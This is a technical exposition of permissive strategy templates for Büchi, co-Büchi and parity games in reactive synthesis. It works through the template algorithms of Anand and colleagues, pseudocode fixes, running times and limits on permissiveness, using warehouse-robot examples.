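The template with two co-live edges at the bay fails the first condition. The template for "$g$ infinitely often" fails the second if $c\to g$ is also marked co-live. The crossing still has a free edge, $c\to a$, but its only edge in the live group is $c\to g$, which the robot must eventually stop taking.

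The formula that Anand and colleagues give allows some plays to visit a vertex with a conflict of this second kind infinitely often, although they describe such a vertex as one that the play must eventually stop visiting. In the example just given, the robot can alternate between $a\to b$ and $a\to g$ at the bay and always turn back at the crossing. It may then visit the crossing infinitely often, but it also takes $a\to g$ infinitely often, which satisfies the group, and it never takes $c\to g$. So a template with a conflict may still have followers. The test is too strict here, but it doesn't require information about where the play goes between visits to a vertex. As Anand and colleagues point out in their survey, a program can check each vertex independently, and the whole check takes time linear in the number of edges.

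The algorithms that compute a template for a single objective always return a conflict-free one. Conflicts appear only when someone combines templates or removes edges from the game.

### Extracting a strategy

A template is a temporal-logic formula, so general methods based on automata could find a strategy that follows it. A conflict-free template allows a much cheaper method:

1. Delete all unsafe and co-live edges.
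2. At each system vertex, rotate through the edges that remain, taking the next one on each visit.

The first condition ensures that at least one edge remains at every vertex. The strategy never takes an unsafe or co-live edge, so it meets the requirement that co-live edges be taken only finitely often. Suppose a play visits the sources of some live group $H$ infinitely often. Since $H$ has finitely many sources, the play visits at least one source $v$ infinitely often. By the second condition, an edge of $H$ remains at $v$, and the rotation reaches it infinitely often. The strategy therefore follows the template, so it wins if the template is winning. Building the strategy takes $O(m)$ time for a graph with $m$ edges. At runtime, the controller needs to store only which edge comes next at each vertex.

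We can run this on the combination of the three templates for the delivery robot. The objective is now to avoid $f$, to use the corridor only finitely often and to deliver infinitely often. The combined template collects all the marks:

$$S=\{c\to f\},\qquad D=\{a\to b\},\qquad \mathcal H=\{\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}\}.$$

The template is conflict-free because the bay keeps $a\to g$ and the crossing keeps both $c\to a$ and $c\to g$. After the deletion, the robot always takes $a\to g$ at the bay and alternates between $c\to a$ and $c\to g$ at the crossing. If the play starts in the corridor and the traffic sends the robot to the crossing, the robot takes $c\to a$ back to the bay, then $a\to g$, and from then on delivers every second step. It never returns to the crossing, so it never takes $c\to g$.

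The rotation has more to do if we drop the corridor objective and with it the co-live edge. The robot then alternates between $a\to b$ and $a\to g$ at the bay as well. Starting at the bay, against traffic that always sends it to the crossing, it repeats the sequence

$$a,\ b,\ c,\ a,\ g,\ a,\ b,\ c,\ g,\ a,\ g$$

with three deliveries in every eleven steps and never more than five steps between them. Against traffic that always lets it out at the desk, it makes two deliveries in every five steps.

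Rotating is sometimes necessary. For the robot that has to keep returning to two desks from one junction, a template can contain one live group for the edge to each desk, and rotating sends the robot to each in turn. But rotating may not be the best strategy for battery use or travel time, and a designer who cares about these can choose any other schedule that follows the template, such as taking the direct lane on every third visit to the bay.

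### Where the conditions came from

The three conditions first appeared as assumptions about the environment in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023). That paper studies how much help from the environment is enough for the system player to win games it cannot win alone. Later that year, the work on strategy templates applied the same conditions to the system player's own edges.

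Suppose the warehouse closes both of the robot's own routes to the desk, $a\to g$ and $c\to g$. The robot can then reach the desk only if the corridor traffic lets it out there, which hostile traffic never will. If the robot and the traffic cooperate, they can still achieve infinitely many deliveries from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $g$, so these vertices form the cooperative winning region. Anand and colleagues look for an assumption $\Psi$ about the traffic that lets the robot win from this region, and they impose three requirements on $\Psi$.

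An assumption $\Psi$ is *sufficient* if, from every vertex of the cooperative winning region, the system player has a strategy that wins against every environment strategy satisfying $\Psi$. The empty assumption, which allows all traffic, is not sufficient here. The live group $\{b\to g\}$ is sufficient because the robot can take $a\to b$ and $c\to a$, which brings it into the corridor infinitely often and therefore to the desk infinitely often.

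An assumption is *implementable* if the environment player can enforce it from every vertex, whatever the system player does. Suppose we instead assume unconditionally that the traffic takes $b\to g$ infinitely often. A robot that starts at the crossing can drive down the stairs, and the traffic then cannot satisfy the assumption. No environment strategy satisfies this assumption in all its plays, so every robot strategy counts as winning under it, including driving down the stairs. The live group avoids this problem because it requires nothing of the traffic once the robot stops coming to the corridor.

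An assumption $\Psi$ is *permissive* if it holds in every play that satisfies the objective $\Phi$, that is, if $\mathcal L(\Phi)\subseteq\mathcal L(\Psi)$, where $\mathcal L(\cdot)$ is the set of plays that satisfy a formula. The assumption that the traffic takes $b\to c$ only finitely often is sufficient and implementable but not permissive, because it excludes the play that repeats $a,b,c,a,b,g$, in which the robot delivers infinitely often. The live group $\{b\to g\}$ is permissive, since $b\to g$ is the only remaining way to reach the desk.

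Permissiveness matters when engineers design the other component separately. The traffic may have its own controller, whose task includes sending vehicles to the crossing infinitely often. That task contradicts the assumption that $b\to c$ is co-live but is compatible with the live group. Earlier work required assumptions to be sufficient and implementable. Anand and colleagues added permissiveness so that an assumption would not rule out solutions before anyone had designed the other component.

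Anand and colleagues define sufficiency in terms of environment strategies whose plays all satisfy $\Psi$. One could instead require that each play of the system player's strategy violates $\Psi$ or satisfies $\Phi$. In the full version of the paper, they show that the two definitions can differ. In their example, the environment player can stay at a vertex or leave it by an edge $e_0$, after which the system player chooses between $e_1$ and $e_2$. The objective $\Phi$ is that the token eventually stays at the first vertex forever, and the assumption $\Psi$ is that the system player answers the first use of $e_0$ with $e_1$. The environment player cannot control that answer, so it can guarantee $\Psi$ only by never leaving. Every system strategy therefore wins under the first definition. Under the second, a strategy that always answers with $e_1$ fails, because if the environment player keeps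 leaving, the play satisfies $\Psi$ and violates $\Phi$. This cannot happen with assumptions built from the edge conditions. The environment player can enforce them by restricting only its own moves, and every play that satisfies them can be produced by an environment strategy that always satisfies them.

An older method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann used only unsafe edges and single live edges and looked for minimal assumptions, which is NP-hard. Anand and colleagues gave up minimality and obtained an algorithm that takes $O(n^4)$ time on a parity game with $n$ vertices. They compared their tool SImPA with GIST, an implementation of the older method, on 230 parity games from a synthesis competition. SImPA was faster on all of them. GIST exceeded the one-hour limit on 59 games and failed to find a sufficient assumption on another 20. GIST's running times come from a version that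 Anand and colleagues wrote themselves, because the original was no longer available. The failures to find an assumption do not depend on the code, because single live edges and unsafe edges cannot express a sufficient assumption for some games, including simple ones with a co-Büchi objective.

### Conditional live groups

For parity objectives, the three conditions are not enough to meet all three requirements. The paper therefore adds conditional live groups. A conditional live group is a pair of a set of vertices $R$ and a set of live groups $\mathcal H_R$, and it stands for the formula

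$$\Box\Diamond R\ \Rightarrow\ \Lambda_{\text{live}}(\mathcal H_R).$$

The live groups in $\mathcal H_R$ apply only if the play visits $R$ infinitely often.

A maintenance crew that the environment controls illustrates why parity objectives need this. The crew can rest at $r$ (priority 0), block an aisle at $k$ (priority 1) or clear the aisle at $w$ (priority 2). From $r$ it can stay or go to $k$ or $w$, and from either of these it returns to $r$. The parity objective allows the crew to block the aisle infinitely often only if it also clears the aisle infinitely often. The crew can satisfy this objective in two very different ways, by resting forever or by blocking and clearing the aisle in turn forever.

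A permissive assumption has to allow both plays. The live group $\{r\to w\}$ would exclude the first, and marking $r\to k$ as co-live would exclude the second. To allow endless rest, any live group with an edge from $r$ must contain $r\to r$, but then it also allows the crew to repeat $r,r,k$ forever and never clear the aisle. The conditional live group with $R=\{k\}$ and $\mathcal H_R=\{\{r\to w\}\}$ solves the problem. If the crew blocks the aisle infinitely often, it must go to clear it infinitely often, and otherwise it is free.

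A winning strategy template does not have to allow every winning play. If the system player controlled the crew, we could mark $r\to k$ as co-live, even though this would exclude the strategies that keep blocking and clearing. For this reason, Anand and colleagues can build winning templates for all parity games from unsafe edges, co-live edges and ordinary live groups. The contract paper still uses conditional live groups because its components make assumptions about each other, and neither should rule out a form of cooperation that the other might need.

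## Computing a template for Büchi, co-Büchi and parity games

An algorithm that solves a game already finds the information needed for a template. It computes the vertices from which a player can force the token into some set, and for each system vertex among them it finds at least one edge that leads there. It can return a strategy by keeping one such edge per vertex, or a template by keeping them all and recording how often the system player must or may take them. Anand and colleagues describe this as careful bookkeeping while solving the game. Their 2023 paper gives four algorithms, one each for safety, Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives.

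Below, $n$ is the number of vertices, $m$ the number of edges, $V$ the vertex set of the current graph, and $E(X,Y)$ the set of edges from $X$ to $Y$.

### Safety: edges that leave the winning region

For the objective $\Box U$, the algorithm computes the environment player's attractor to the vertices outside $U$. The winning region $W$ contains all vertices outside this attractor. The unsafe edges are the system edges from $W$ to vertices outside $W$. For the objective "never $f$" in the five-vertex game, the only unsafe edge is $c\to f$.

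This computation takes $O(m)$ time. For each vertex, the program keeps a counter of its edges that lead outside the attractor. When a vertex joins the attractor, the program lowers the counter of each predecessor by one, so it looks at every edge only once. An environment vertex joins as soon as one of its edges leads into the attractor, and a system vertex joins when its counter reaches zero. The program then collects the unsafe edges in one more pass over the edges.

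The Büchi and co-Büchi algorithms both begin by solving the game with a standard algorithm, marking the system edges that leave the winning region as unsafe, and deleting all vertices outside the region. The marks exclude no winning strategy, because the environment player wins from every vertex outside the region. The system player can win from every vertex in the remaining game.

### Büchi: layers around the goal

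For the objective $\Box\Diamond I$, the algorithm works outwards from the goal set $I$:

1. Let $A$ be the universal attractor of $I$.
2. Let $B$ be the set of system vertices outside $A$ that have an edge into $A$.
3. Add the live group $E(B,A)$ to the template.
4. Replace $I$ by $A\cup B$ and go back to step 1, until the set covers the whole game.

The vertices in $A$ need no instructions. The vertices in $B$ do, because the system player could keep choosing an edge that leads elsewhere.

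When the delivery robot has to visit $g$ infinitely often, deleting $f$ leaves $a$, $b$, $c$ and $g$. The universal attractor of $\{g\}$ is $\{g\}$. Both $a$ and $c$ have an edge to $g$, so $B=\{a,c\}$ and the first live group is $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$. In the next round, both edges from $b$ lead into $\{a,c,g\}$, so $b$ joins the universal attractor and the algorithm stops. For the patrol robot with goal $q$, the only live group is $\{p\to q\}$.

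Goals further away produce more groups. Suppose the factory robot moves between neighbouring cells on a grid with rows $A_1,A_2,A_3$ and $B_1,B_2,B_3$, and its goal is $B_3$. The first round yields a group with the moves from $A_3$ and $B_2$ to $B_3$, and the second a group with the moves from $A_2$ and $B_1$ to $A_3$ and $B_2$. In the third round, $A_1$ joins the universal attractor because both its neighbours are already in the set, so it needs no group. If the two groups were merged, the robot could satisfy the merged group by moving back and forth between $A_2$ and $A_3$ forever. With separate groups, a robot that keeps returning to $A_3$ must also keep moving on to $B_3$.

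The rounds cover the whole game. If the set stopped growing before covering the whole game, no remaining system vertex would have an edge into it, and every remaining environment vertex would have an edge that avoids it. The environment player could then keep the token outside the set forever, so the system player could not have won from those vertices.

Every strategy that follows the template wins. Suppose instead that one of its plays visits the goal only finitely often, and take the earliest round that added a vertex the play visits infinitely often. If that vertex joined through the universal attractor, the play must also return infinitely often to a vertex from an earlier round, which contradicts the choice of round. If the vertex is in $B$, the live group makes the play enter $A$ infinitely often, and from $A$ the play must reach a vertex from an earlier round, which gives the same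 contradiction.

Each round adds at least one vertex and takes $O(m)$ time, so all rounds together take $O(nm)$ time. Solving the Büchi game beforehand also takes $O(nm)$ time.

The pseudocode in Anand and colleagues' paper defines $B$ slightly differently, as all vertices from which the system player can force the next step into $A$, including vertices of $A$ itself. On the delivery game, this adds a second live group of all seven edges among $a,b,c,g$, which every play in the region satisfies anyway. The group also contains edges of the environment player. Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, exclude such edges by defining templates to contain only the controlled player's own edges. Restricting $B$ to new system vertices, as in the steps above, avoids both problems.

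### Co-Büchi: a safe core and the way back to it

For the objective $\Diamond\Box I$, the system player has to bring the token to a place where it can keep it inside $I$ and then stop leaving. After the restriction to the winning region, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the safety game $\Box I$ on the current graph. Call its winning region $A$ the safe core, and mark every edge that leaves $A$ as co-live.
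2. Let $B$ be the vertices outside $A$ from which the system player can force the next step into $A$. Mark every edge from $B$ that does not lead into $A$ as co-live, and add $B$ to $A$. Repeat this step until no more vertices join.
3. Delete $A$ from the graph and return to step 1, until no vertices are left.

Only system edges receive marks. All outgoing edges of an environment vertex in the core stay in the core, since otherwise the environment player could break the safety objective. An environment vertex joins $B$ only if all its outgoing edges lead into $A$.

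With the objective "$b$ only finitely often" in the five-vertex game, the safe core is $\{a,c,g,f\}$, because the robot can always choose the direct lane at $a$. The only edge leaving the core is $a\to b$, which becomes co-live. Step 2 then adds the corridor $b$ without marking any edges, since both edges from $b$ lead into the core. A co-live edge can also lie several moves before the forbidden vertex. A separate six-vertex example from Anand and colleagues also has the objective of visiting a vertex $b$ only finitely often. There the algorithm marks the edge $d\to e$ as co-live because moving to $e$ leads unavoidably to $b$.

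Some games need more than one pass through the three steps. Suppose a robot can wait in an aisle $r$, where the staff either leave it alone or push it through a puddle $k$ to its dock $p$. At the dock, it can stay or drive back to the aisle. It must avoid the puddle from some point on.

The staff own the aisle $r$, with edges $r\to r$ and $r\to k$. The puddle $k$ has only the edge $k\to p$, and the robot owns the dock $p$, with edges $p\to p$ and $p\to r$. The first core is $\{p\}$. It excludes $r$ because the staff can always push the robot from the aisle into the puddle. The algorithm marks $p\to r$ as co-live and adds $k$, but not $r$, since the staff may leave the robot in the aisle forever. On the second pass only $r$ and its self-loop remain, so $\{r\}$ is a core. A robot that follows the template eventually stays forever in either the aisle or the dock.

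The general proof follows the same pattern. Let the first part be the set that the first pass deletes, the second part the set that the second pass deletes, and so on. A play that follows the template eventually stops taking co-live edges, and from then on it cannot move from an earlier part to a later one. The environment player may still move it from a later part to an earlier one, as the staff do in the aisle, but only finitely many times, because there are finitely many parts. The play therefore eventually stays in a single part. There, every remaining edge from a vertex outside the core leads closer to the core, and no remaining edge leaves the core, so the play ends up in the core, which is a subset of $I$.

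The algorithm also terminates. After each deletion, the system player still wins from every remaining vertex, so the next core cannot be empty. If it were, the environment player could force the token out of $I$ infinitely often from every remaining vertex. The algorithm makes at most $n$ passes of $O(m)$ time each, so it runs in $O(nm)$ time.

Whether $B$ contains all suitable vertices or only new ones matters much more here than in the Büchi algorithm. In both the technical report of February 2023 and the later full version of the paper, Anand and colleagues let $B$ contain every vertex from which the system player can force the next step into $A$. This includes every vertex of the core, so a program that follows the pseudocode exactly marks the edges inside the core as co-live. For the patrol robot that must eventually stay at the dock, $\Diamond\Box\{p\}$, the core is $\{p\}$ and the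 pseudocode gives $B=\{p,q\}$. All three edges of the game become co-live, and no strategy can follow the template. If $B$ contains only the new vertex $q$, the only co-live edge is $p\to q$. Anand and colleagues' correctness proof assumes that $B$ contains only new vertices.

### Zielonka's recursion

The parity algorithm extends Zielonka's recursive method, which splits the vertices into the region $W_0$ where the system player wins and the region $W_1$ where the environment player wins. Phalakarn and colleagues present the method in its plain form, but in their version the lowest recurring priority decides the winner, while here the highest does.

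The method relies on two properties of attractors. If we delete one player's attractor from a graph, every remaining vertex still has an outgoing edge, so the remaining graph is again a game. Only the opponent can move from the remaining graph into the deleted part, because any vertex from which the player could do so would already be in the attractor.

Let $d$ be the highest priority in the current graph and $C_d$ the vertices that carry it.

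Suppose $d$ is even, so the system player wants to see it infinitely often. Let $A$ be the system player's attractor to $C_d$. The algorithm deletes $A$ and solves the game on the remaining vertices. If the system player wins from all of them, it wins from every vertex of the original graph. It forces a visit to $C_d$ whenever the token is in $A$, and elsewhere it plays its winning strategy for the smaller game. Either the token enters $A$ infinitely often and so visits $C_d$ infinitely often, or it eventually stays in the smaller game, where the system player wins.

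If the environment player wins from some set in the smaller game, it also wins from that set in the whole graph, because the system player cannot escape into $A$. The algorithm marks this set and the environment player's attractor to it as won by the environment player, deletes both, and solves the remaining game from scratch.

When $d$ is odd, the players swap roles, and $A$ is the environment player's attractor to $C_d$. If the system player wins from no vertex of the smaller game, it wins from no vertex of the whole game. Otherwise it wins from some non-empty set $W$ in the smaller game. It still wins from $W$ in the whole game, because the environment player has no edge from $W$ into $A$. The system player also wins from its attractor $B$ to $W$, so the algorithm deletes $B$ and solves the rest.

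### What the template version adds

In the even case, when the system player wins the whole smaller game, the algorithm keeps the marks from that game and runs the Büchi procedure from $C_d$ to add live groups that lead through $A$ to $C_d$. The play can move between the smaller game and $A$ any number of times, because if it keeps returning to $A$, it also keeps reaching priority $d$. When the environment player wins somewhere in the smaller game, the algorithm discards the marks it found there and returns only those from the second recursive call.

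When $d$ is odd, the algorithm marks the edges $E(W,V\setminus W)$ as co-live. A play that stays in $W$ wins, but one that leaves $W$ may then visit priority $d$, and this must not happen infinitely often. The algorithm also adds live groups that lead through $B$ to $W$, so that the play cannot stay in $B$ forever without reaching $W$. It keeps the marks from both recursive calls. When the outermost call has finished, it marks all system edges from $W_0$ to $W_1$ as unsafe.

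A co-Büchi objective is a parity objective with priorities 2 and 3. For this objective, the odd case of the parity algorithm finds the same safe cores as the co-Büchi algorithm. Outside the cores, the parity template uses live groups, while the co-Büchi template uses co-live edges. The same strategies follow both templates, since the play ends up in a core and takes the edges outside it only finitely often.

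The printed parity algorithm also has problems in the lines that add live groups. In the odd case, the layers start from $W$ and are supposed to grow until they cover the whole graph, but they can only fill $B$, so the loop never ends if $B$ is smaller than the graph. In the even case, the pseudocode avoids this by first restricting the graph to $A$. But the restriction also removes the edges that lead out of $A$, which can make it look as though a vertex's owner has no choice.

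The following game shows what goes wrong. The system player wins from every vertex by always taking $v\to x$.

| Vertex | Owner | Priority | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | system | 1 | $u\to v$ |
| $v$ | system | 1 | $v\to x$, $v\to w$ |
| $x$ | environment | 2 | $x\to u$ |
| $w$ | environment | 0 | $w\to w$, $w\to u$ |

The highest priority is 2, and the attractor to $x$ is $A=\{u,v,x\}$. The only edge of $v$ inside $A$ leads to $x$, so the universal attractor covers $A$ at once, and no live group requires the system player to take $v\to x$. A strategy that always takes $v\to w$ therefore follows the template. If the environment player always answers with $w\to u$, the play repeats $u,v,w$, and the system player loses because the highest priority in this cycle is 1.

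To fix both cases, the procedure should stop as soon as its layers fill the attractor, but treat a vertex as forced only if all its edges in the current graph lead into the set. In this game, $v$ is then not forced, because $v\to w$ does not lead into the set, and $\{v\to x\}$ becomes a live group.

### The five-vertex game, call by call

In the delivery game, let $b$ have priority 3, $g$ priority 2, and $a$, $c$ and $f$ priority 1. The robot has to deliver infinitely often and use the corridor only finitely often. The algorithm makes five calls.

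1. The outermost call receives all five vertices. The highest priority is 3, at $b$, and it is odd. The environment's attractor to $\{b\}$ is $\{b\}$, because the robot can choose $a\to g$ at the bay, and the only edge of $g$ leads to $a$. The algorithm deletes $b$ and solves the rest.
2. The second call receives $a,c,g,f$. The highest priority is now 2, at $g$. The system player's attractor to $\{g\}$ is $\{a,c,g\}$, and only $f$ remains outside.
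3. The third call receives $f$ alone, with priority 1 and a self-loop. The environment player wins. Back in the second call, the environment's attractor to $\{f\}$ within $a,c,g,f$ is just $\{f\}$, since the robot has other edges at $c$. The algorithm deletes $f$ and solves the rest from scratch.
4. The fourth call receives $a,c,g$. The system player's attractor to $\{g\}$ covers this graph, so the system player wins everywhere. With $b$ gone, the only edge of $a$ leads to $g$, and both edges of $c$ lead into $\{a,g\}$. Play must visit the desk whatever the robot does, and the algorithm adds no live group.
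5. The outermost call now knows that the system player wins from $W=\{a,c,g\}$ in the graph without $b$. It marks the edges that leave $W$ as co-live. These are $a\to b$ and $c\to f$. The attractor to $W$ also contains $b$, because both edges of $b$ lead into $W$, and this again requires no live group. The fifth call receives the remaining vertex $f$ and gives it to the environment player.

The winning region is $\{a,b,c,g\}$. Its only edge to the outside is $c\to f$, which becomes unsafe. The edge is then both unsafe and co-live, and we can drop the weaker mark. The result is

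$$S=\{c\to f\},\qquad D=\{a\to b\},\qquad \mathcal H=\emptyset .$$

A program that follows the pseudocode as printed gets stuck in the outermost call, where the layers around $\{a,c,g\}$ take in $b$ but never reach $f$. With a repair, it would also return a live group with all four edges among $a,c,g$, which every play in the winning region satisfies.

Combining separate templates for the stairwell, the corridor and the deliveries gave the same two marks and the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$. The parity algorithm omits the group because it is redundant here. Once the robot stops taking $a\to b$, it keeps returning to the bay and takes $a\to g$ on every visit.

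If we lower the priority of the corridor $b$ to 1, the robot only has to deliver infinitely often. The algorithm again deletes $f$, but $b$ stays in the graph, so $a$ keeps its edge to $b$ and is no longer forced. The last call produces the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$, as the Büchi algorithm does.

Anand and colleagues illustrate the recursion on a game with eight vertices and priorities up to 6. The system player can force a visit to priority 6 only from the vertex $d$, which has that priority, and its neighbour $h$. Without these two, the highest priority is 5, at a vertex $c$, and without $c$ as well it is 4, at a vertex $b$. The innermost call adds live groups for the vertices that must rely on priority 2 to win. As the recursion returns, the algorithm adds the live group $\{a\to b\}$ to reach priority 4, marks $b\to c$ as co-live so that the play eventually stops visiting priority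 5, and adds the live group $\{h\to d\}$ to reach priority 6. The system player wins from all eight vertices.

### Why every strategy that follows the template wins

Anand and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of vertices, assuming that the claim holds for all smaller graphs. A play that starts in the winning region and follows the template never leaves the region, because the system player's edges out of it are unsafe and the environment player has no edges out of it.

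If $d$ is even and the system player wins everywhere, a play that follows the template either visits $A$ infinitely often or eventually stays in the smaller game. In the first case, the live groups bring the play to $C_d$ infinitely often, by the same argument as for Büchi games, and the system player wins because $d$ is the highest priority. In the second case, the play follows the template for the smaller game, so the system player wins by the induction hypothesis. If the environment player wins from some vertices of the smaller game, the system player's winning region lies in the graph of the second recursive call, and the induction hypothesis applies there.

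If $d$ is odd and the play visits $B$ infinitely often, the live groups bring it to $W$ infinitely often. It can leave $W$ only along co-live edges, so it leaves finitely often and eventually stays in $W$, where it follows the template of the smaller game and wins. If the play visits $B$ only finitely often, it eventually stays in the graph of the second recursive call, where the hypothesis applies again.

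The argument works because all three conditions still hold after a finite prefix of the play is removed. If a play follows the whole template and eventually stays in one part of the graph, it also follows the marks that the algorithm made when it processed that part alone. The algorithm can therefore combine marks from different recursive calls in a single template.

The template is also conflict-free. Unsafe edges leave the winning region. Co-live edges leave a set $W$ in which the system player wins a smaller game. Every system vertex in $W$ has an edge that stays in $W$, since otherwise the system player could not win there. If a vertex lies in several nested sets of this kind, an edge that stays in the innermost one is neither unsafe nor co-live. The template therefore meets the first of the two conditions for being conflict-free.

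The condition on live groups holds because an edge in a live group is never unsafe or co-live. Such an edge leads from one layer of an attractor to an earlier layer or to the target. The attractor lies inside every region that the algorithm later closes off with co-live or unsafe edges, so the edge never leaves such a region. The edges marked in the smaller games start at other vertices, so it is not one of them either.

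### Running time

| Objective | Marks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| safety | unsafe edges | $O(m)$ |
| Büchi | unsafe edges, live groups | $O(nm)$ |
| co-Büchi | unsafe edges, co-live edges | $O(nm)$ |
| parity, highest priority $d$ | all three | $n^{d+O(1)}$ |

The bound for parity comes from the two recursive calls. The first call loses all vertices of priority $d$, and the second loses at least one vertex. If we follow the chain of second calls, we meet at most $n$ graphs, each of which starts one first call with a lower highest priority. With $T_d(n)$ for the worst-case time, this gives

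$$T_d(n)\ \le\ n\cdot T_{d-1}(n)+n^{O(1)},$$

and hence $n^{d+O(1)}$.

These bounds match those of the standard algorithms that return a single strategy. An attractor computation already examines every edge into the current set, so recording them all adds little work. With $B$ restricted to new vertices, each system vertex is a source of at most one live group, so each edge belongs to at most one group and the whole template has size $O(m)$.

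Anand and colleagues conclude that computing a template requires no additional computation. This holds for the worst-case bounds, but a particular run may well take longer. Computing an ordinary attractor takes $O(m)$ time, while computing the layers that produce live groups takes $O(nm)$ if the program recomputes the universal attractor in every round. For parity games, this factor of $n$ is absorbed by the $O(1)$ term in the exponent.

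Zielonka's algorithm, the other side of this comparison, does not have the best known bound. In 2002, the permissive multi-strategy of Bernet and colleagues could already be computed in time with about half the exponent. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* later reduced the time for deciding the winner to $2^{(\log n)^{O(1)}}$. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $n^{d}$ when the number of priorities grows in proportion to the number of vertices. With a small fixed number of priorities, as in Büchi games, $n^{d+O(1)}$ is polynomial, so the difference matters less.

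A faster solver returns only the winning region, and therefore the unsafe edges. The other marks depend on regions that Zielonka's recursion finds along the way, but the solver can find these too. Suppose we have restricted the game to its winning region, so that the system player wins everywhere. If $d$ is even, the environment player wins nowhere after we delete $A$, so we continue with one smaller game. If $d$ is odd, one call to the solver finds $W$, and we continue separately on two disjoint sets, the vertices in $W$ and those outside $B$. Each step either removes a vertex or splits the graph into two non-empty parts, so the whole template needs at most $2n$ calls to the solver. With a quasi-polynomial solver, the total time is therefore quasi-polynomial. The exponent $d$ in Anand and colleagues' bound comes from finding the regions with Zielonka's method, and computing the template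 adds only polynomial work.

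## Which winning strategies a template keeps and which it excludes

A conflict-free template never excludes a winning strategy because of what the strategy does in finite time. The system player can follow any finite path that uses no unsafe edge for as long as the environment's moves match it, and then rotate through the edges that are neither unsafe nor co-live. This strategy follows the template because the co-live and live-group conditions do not depend on any finite beginning of a play. In the templates that the algorithms compute, unsafe edges lead out of the winning region, so no winning strategy takes them from inside it. Every finite history that a winning strategy can produce from the winning region is therefore also a history of some strategy that follows the template.

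Even there, the system player has much freedom. It may use unmarked edges in any order and as often as it likes, and it may leave longer and longer gaps between its uses of a live group. For example, the delivery robot with goal $g$ has the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ and the unsafe edge $c\to f$. The robot can always turn back at the crossing and take the corridor $n$ times before its $n$th use of the direct lane. If the traffic always sends it to the crossing, the time between deliveries grows without limit and the robot needs an unbounded counter, but the strategy still follows the template. Any other sequence of numbers could replace $1,2,3,\dots$, so uncountably many strategies follow this template.

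### Safety templates lose nothing

The safety templates of Anand and colleagues are maximally permissive, but only for plays that start in the winning region. Suppose the staff could carry the robot from the foot of the stairs back to the bay. A play that starts at $f$ has already violated "never $f$", so a winning strategy may let the robot drive down the stairs again in that play, although the template forbids it. Phalakarn and colleagues avoid this by considering only plays from the winning region. In their definition, a template $T$ is no more permissive than $T'$ if every such play that satisfies $T$ also satisfies $T'$. The comparisons below follow this convention.

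The templates for Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives are winning but in general not maximally permissive. Anand and colleagues find the same division in games with simultaneous moves.

### When the environment helps

Anand and colleagues' counterexample for Büchi games has three vertices, here renamed $x$, $y$ and $z$. The system player owns $x$ and the goal vertex $z$, and the environment player owns $y$. From $x$ the system player can stay, move to $y$ or move to $z$. From $z$ it can move to $x$ or $y$, and from $y$ the environment player moves to $x$ or $z$. The algorithm returns the live group $\{x\to z\}$.

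The system player can use a strategy that always moves from $z$ to $x$, and from $x$ to $y$ unless the environment player has just sent the token from $y$ back to $x$. In that case, the system player moves from $x$ to $z$. This strategy wins because the environment player can send the token back to $x$ only once before each visit to $z$. But if the environment player always moves from $y$ to $z$, the play repeats $x,y,z$. It visits $x$ infinitely often without ever taking $x\to z$, so the strategy does not follow the template.

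In their survey, Anand and colleagues give a similar example and note that templates may exclude strategies with memory that react to the environment and restrict the system less when the environment unexpectedly starts to help. A live group counts only the system player's moves, so when the environment player brings the token to the goal, the objective is met but the system player's obligation under the template remains.

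The template can also exclude memoryless winning strategies. In the delivery game, the memoryless strategy that always takes $a\to b$ and $c\to g$ violates the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ in the same way when the traffic always lets the robot out at the desk. The template therefore keeps only two of the game's three memoryless winning strategies. A shield that enforced it would eventually have to interfere with a robot that was already delivering reliably.

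A different template, consisting of the live group $\{c\to g\}$ and the unsafe edge $c\to f$, keeps all three. If the robot visits the crossing infinitely often, it must go on to the desk infinitely often. If it eventually stops visiting the crossing, only $a$, $b$ and $g$ remain, and every cycle among them passes through the desk. The template is therefore winning. The strategy with $a\to b$ and $c\to g$ follows it, and so do the two memoryless strategies that always take the direct lane, since they visit the crossing at most once.

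A small change to the Büchi algorithm would find this template. The algorithm adds $a$ and $c$ to the first layer together. If it added only $c$, both edges of $b$ would lead into the set, then both edges of $a$ would too, and no further live group would be necessary. The order matters, because if the algorithm started with $a$ instead, it would return $\{a\to g\}$, which is stricter than the original group.

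A drawback of the group $\{c\to g\}$ is that it excludes a strategy the original group allows, in which the robot alternates at the bay between the direct lane and the corridor and always turns back at the crossing.

### No winning template keeps both strategies

No third template keeps all the winning strategies that the other two keep. The following proof is a worked argument for the five-vertex game, not a published theorem.

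Three strategies matter:

- the *corridor strategy* always takes $a\to b$ and $c\to g$, and wins;
- the *alternating strategy* always takes $c\to a$ and alternates between $a\to g$ and $a\to b$, and wins;
- the *circling strategy* always takes $a\to b$ and $c\to a$, and loses if the traffic always sends the robot to the crossing.

Suppose the corridor strategy and the alternating strategy both follow some template $(S,D,\mathcal H)$. We show that the circling strategy follows it too.

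The alternating strategy takes both $a\to b$ and $c\to a$ infinitely often when traffic always moves $b\to c$, so neither edge can be unsafe or co-live. The circling strategy uses only these two edges, so it satisfies the conditions given by $S$ and $D$.

Now let $H$ be a live group in $\mathcal H$. If $a$ is one of its sources, the corridor strategy against traffic that always moves $b\to g$ produces a play that repeats $a,b,g$. Its only system edge is $a\to b$, so $H$ must contain $a\to b$. Every play of the circling strategy from the winning region takes $a\to b$ infinitely often, so it satisfies the condition for $H$.

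If $a$ is not a source of $H$, all edges of $H$ start at $c$. Against traffic that always moves $b\to c$, the alternating strategy visits $c$ infinitely often and leaves it only by $c\to a$, so $H$ must contain $c\to a$. The circling strategy also leaves $c$ only by this edge, so it satisfies the condition for $H$ whenever it visits $c$ infinitely often.

The circling strategy therefore follows the template, so the template is not winning. A greatest winning template would have to keep the corridor strategy, because the template with $\{c\to g\}$ keeps it, and the alternating strategy, because the template with $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$ keeps it. So the five-vertex game has no greatest winning template of this class.

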